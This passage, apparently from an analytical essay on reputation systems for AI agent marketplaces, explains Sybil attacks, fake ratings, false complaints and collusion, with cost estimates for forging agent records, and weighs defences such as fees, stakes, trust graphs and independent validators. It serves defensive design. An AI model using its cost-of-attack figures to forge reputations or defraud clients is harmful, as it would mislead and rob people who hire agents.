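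Raising the fee doesn't solve the problem. If the fake record lets the agent hold $5,000, the fees on the 100 jobs would have to total at least $5,000 to make the fraud unprofitable, which is 500 percent of the jobs' value. Honest agents would have to pay the same rate. At a fee of 1 percent, the forger would have to fake $500,000 of business before paying $5,000 in fees. A platform that relied on fees alone could therefore let an agent hold no more than it had already paid in fees, which is very little for a newcomer.

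Requiring payment works better against false complaints, because a forger must pay a rival for a job before rating it. Ten complaints about $10 jobs cost the forger $100. But if the client is also the evaluator, it can reject each job and get its money back, so the ten complaints cost only about 27 cents in transaction fees. It is better for a platform to count complaints about refunded jobs only if an independent evaluator ruled on the job, because ignoring them all would discard many honest complaints.

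### Why identities are hard to limit

All these forgeries would be harder if each operator could have only one identity. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that an open network cannot enforce this limit by itself.

A computer on the network receives only messages, so it can't tell from these alone whether two names belong to the same person. It can require each name to supply something that one person would find hard to supply twice, such as the solution to a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. But someone with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 people. And unless everyone has to solve a puzzle at the same time, a single computer can solve one after another and collect any number of names.

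Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough identities to satisfy the rule can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that certifies identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well participants coordinate.

A forger can pay transaction fees gradually, but a stake requires the operator to lock up money for all its identities at once. One participant in the ERC-8004 thread proposed requiring stakes, pointing out that ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand of them.

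But locking up money is cheap if the forger gets it back. If each identity requires a $50 stake, a hundred identities tie up $5,000, which costs about $42 a month at 10 percent annual interest. The stake is a serious obstacle only if the platform is likely to catch the forger and keep the money. Honest newcomers also have to put up the $50.

### Why copying defeats a neutral formula

Instead of limiting identities, a platform might look for a formula under which fake ones are useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no neutral formula can do this. They treat a market as a graph, in which each point is an identity and each arrow is a rating. The result depends on three definitions:

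- A formula is **symmetric** if it considers only the pattern of arrows. Two identities in equivalent positions get the same score, whatever their names are.
- In a **Sybil strategy**, one participant splits into several identities, which can rate each other in any way. Their ratings to and from everybody else add up to the same as before.
- A formula is **sybilproof** if no Sybil strategy can make any of a participant's identities draw level with, or overtake, someone who used to rank above that participant.

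The theorem says that no symmetric formula is sybilproof, apart from those that always rank everyone equally.

The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose A and C have both given B a good rating, nobody has rated D, and the formula ranks B above D. D then creates four identities, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and gives them the same ratings:

```
Real market:   A  → B  ← C      D
D's copy:      A′ → B′ ← C′     D′
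```

Swapping the two halves leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric formula must give B′ the same score as B. D owns B′, so one of D's identities now has B's score without having done any work. This works in a market of any size. If D makes nine copies, a client who chooses at random among the top-ranked agents will hire one of D's identities 90% of the time.

Copying a real registry by reposting all 122,798 ratings in the Base data would cost only about $330 at the median price per rating, plus the cost of registering the agents.

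The theorem concerns graphs without dates. A formula could give more weight to older ratings, since a forger can't backdate ratings on a blockchain. But that only makes the forger wait, and honest newcomers would have to wait just as long.

### Choosing where trust starts

The theorem need not apply to asymmetric formulas, which treat some identities differently from the start. In the approach that Cheng and Friedman examine, trust flows from a chosen starting point along arrows that each have a limited capacity. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a network of this kind to limit what agents may spend on strangers.

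Suppose client A is willing to risk up to $20 on agent B directly. It also trusts agent C with $100, and C trusts B with $30. At most $50 of A's trust can reach B, $20 directly and $30 through C. B's operator can create a thousand Sybil identities that trust each other without limit, but all the trust they get from A still has to come through those two links.

A has to apply the $50 limit to B and its Sybil identities together. If it allowed each of the thousand identities $50, it would risk $50,000.

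This limits how much trust B can get but doesn't fully protect rankings. If a competitor gets part of its trust through B, B can lower the competitor's score by cutting that link. Counting only the strongest single path to each agent prevents this, because a path through B can never carry more trust than B receives. A competitor that ranks above B must therefore get its score from a path that doesn't go through B.

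The starting point determines whom everyone has to trust. If each client starts from itself, clients don't have to agree on a common authority, but the same agent will have different scores for different clients. A new client has no experience to start from and must rely on someone else's. If everyone starts from the same few identities, like the pre-trusted members in EigenTrust, all clients get the same scores but have to trust those identities. A program that requests an average from ERC-8004 must list the raters to include, which involves a similar choice.

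### What the defences cost

Each defence also burdens honest newcomers, so a platform has to consider what they pay as well as what a forger pays.

| Defence | Cost to a forger | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only for paid jobs | About $13 for 100 fake $10 jobs on Base | The same fees, but on jobs that earn money; free trials don't count |
| Weighting by the rater's record | Building up or buying established raters | Ratings from new clients count for little |
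| Graph analysis | Finding separate funding, or real clients willing to vouch | Zero trust until someone trusted hires it, and a risk of looking like a fake |
| Independent validation | Doing good work, or bribing the validator | Paying for the checks |

Weighting ratings by the rater's record is easy to introduce. Quicknode's registry explorer, for example, gives less credit to ratings from wallets with little history. But a forger can get around this by creating a hundred wallets, making a few transactions from each and waiting six months to use them. The weighting also means that a newcomer's genuine ratings hardly count if its first clients are new to the market too.

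Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder. With this limit, a thousand fake wallets funded from one source would count about as much as one. A forger could get around it by withdrawing money through many unconnected accounts, which takes more effort than anything the registries require now. The limit would also reduce the weight of honest customers whose wallets come from the same company. It wouldn't affect two real operators, each with its own money, who agree to praise each other.

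Independent validation is harder to fake, but it matters how the validator is chosen. One participant in the discussion thread for *ERC-8183* describes a system that assigns jobs to evaluators at random, with better odds for those who put up larger stakes, so that a client can't choose its own. A forger with a tenth of the total stake would still get its own evaluator for about one job in ten. Under ERC-8183, the platform's fee applies only to completed jobs, so the forger could submit fake jobs at almost no cost until one was assigned to its own evaluator. Counting rejected jobs against the provider would stop this.

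An honest evaluator could also approve a fake job. A forger can hire its own agent to add up ten numbers, and the evaluator will correctly report that the total is right. The evaluator therefore has to set the task as well as judge the result, as a platform does when it gives an agent some filings whose figures it already knows along with the agent's other work.

Suppose a validator charges $5 per task and an agent needs 28 passes in a row to reach a lower bound of 0.90. After any failure, the operator starts again under a new name. An agent that succeeds 97 percent of the time needs about 45 tasks on average, at a cost of $224. One that succeeds 85 percent of the time needs about 625, at a cost of more than $3,100. Unlike the fee on paid jobs, this expense is much higher for bad agents than for good ones. But an operator who plans to steal can run an excellent agent until the theft, and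 would pay the same $224 as an honest newcomer.
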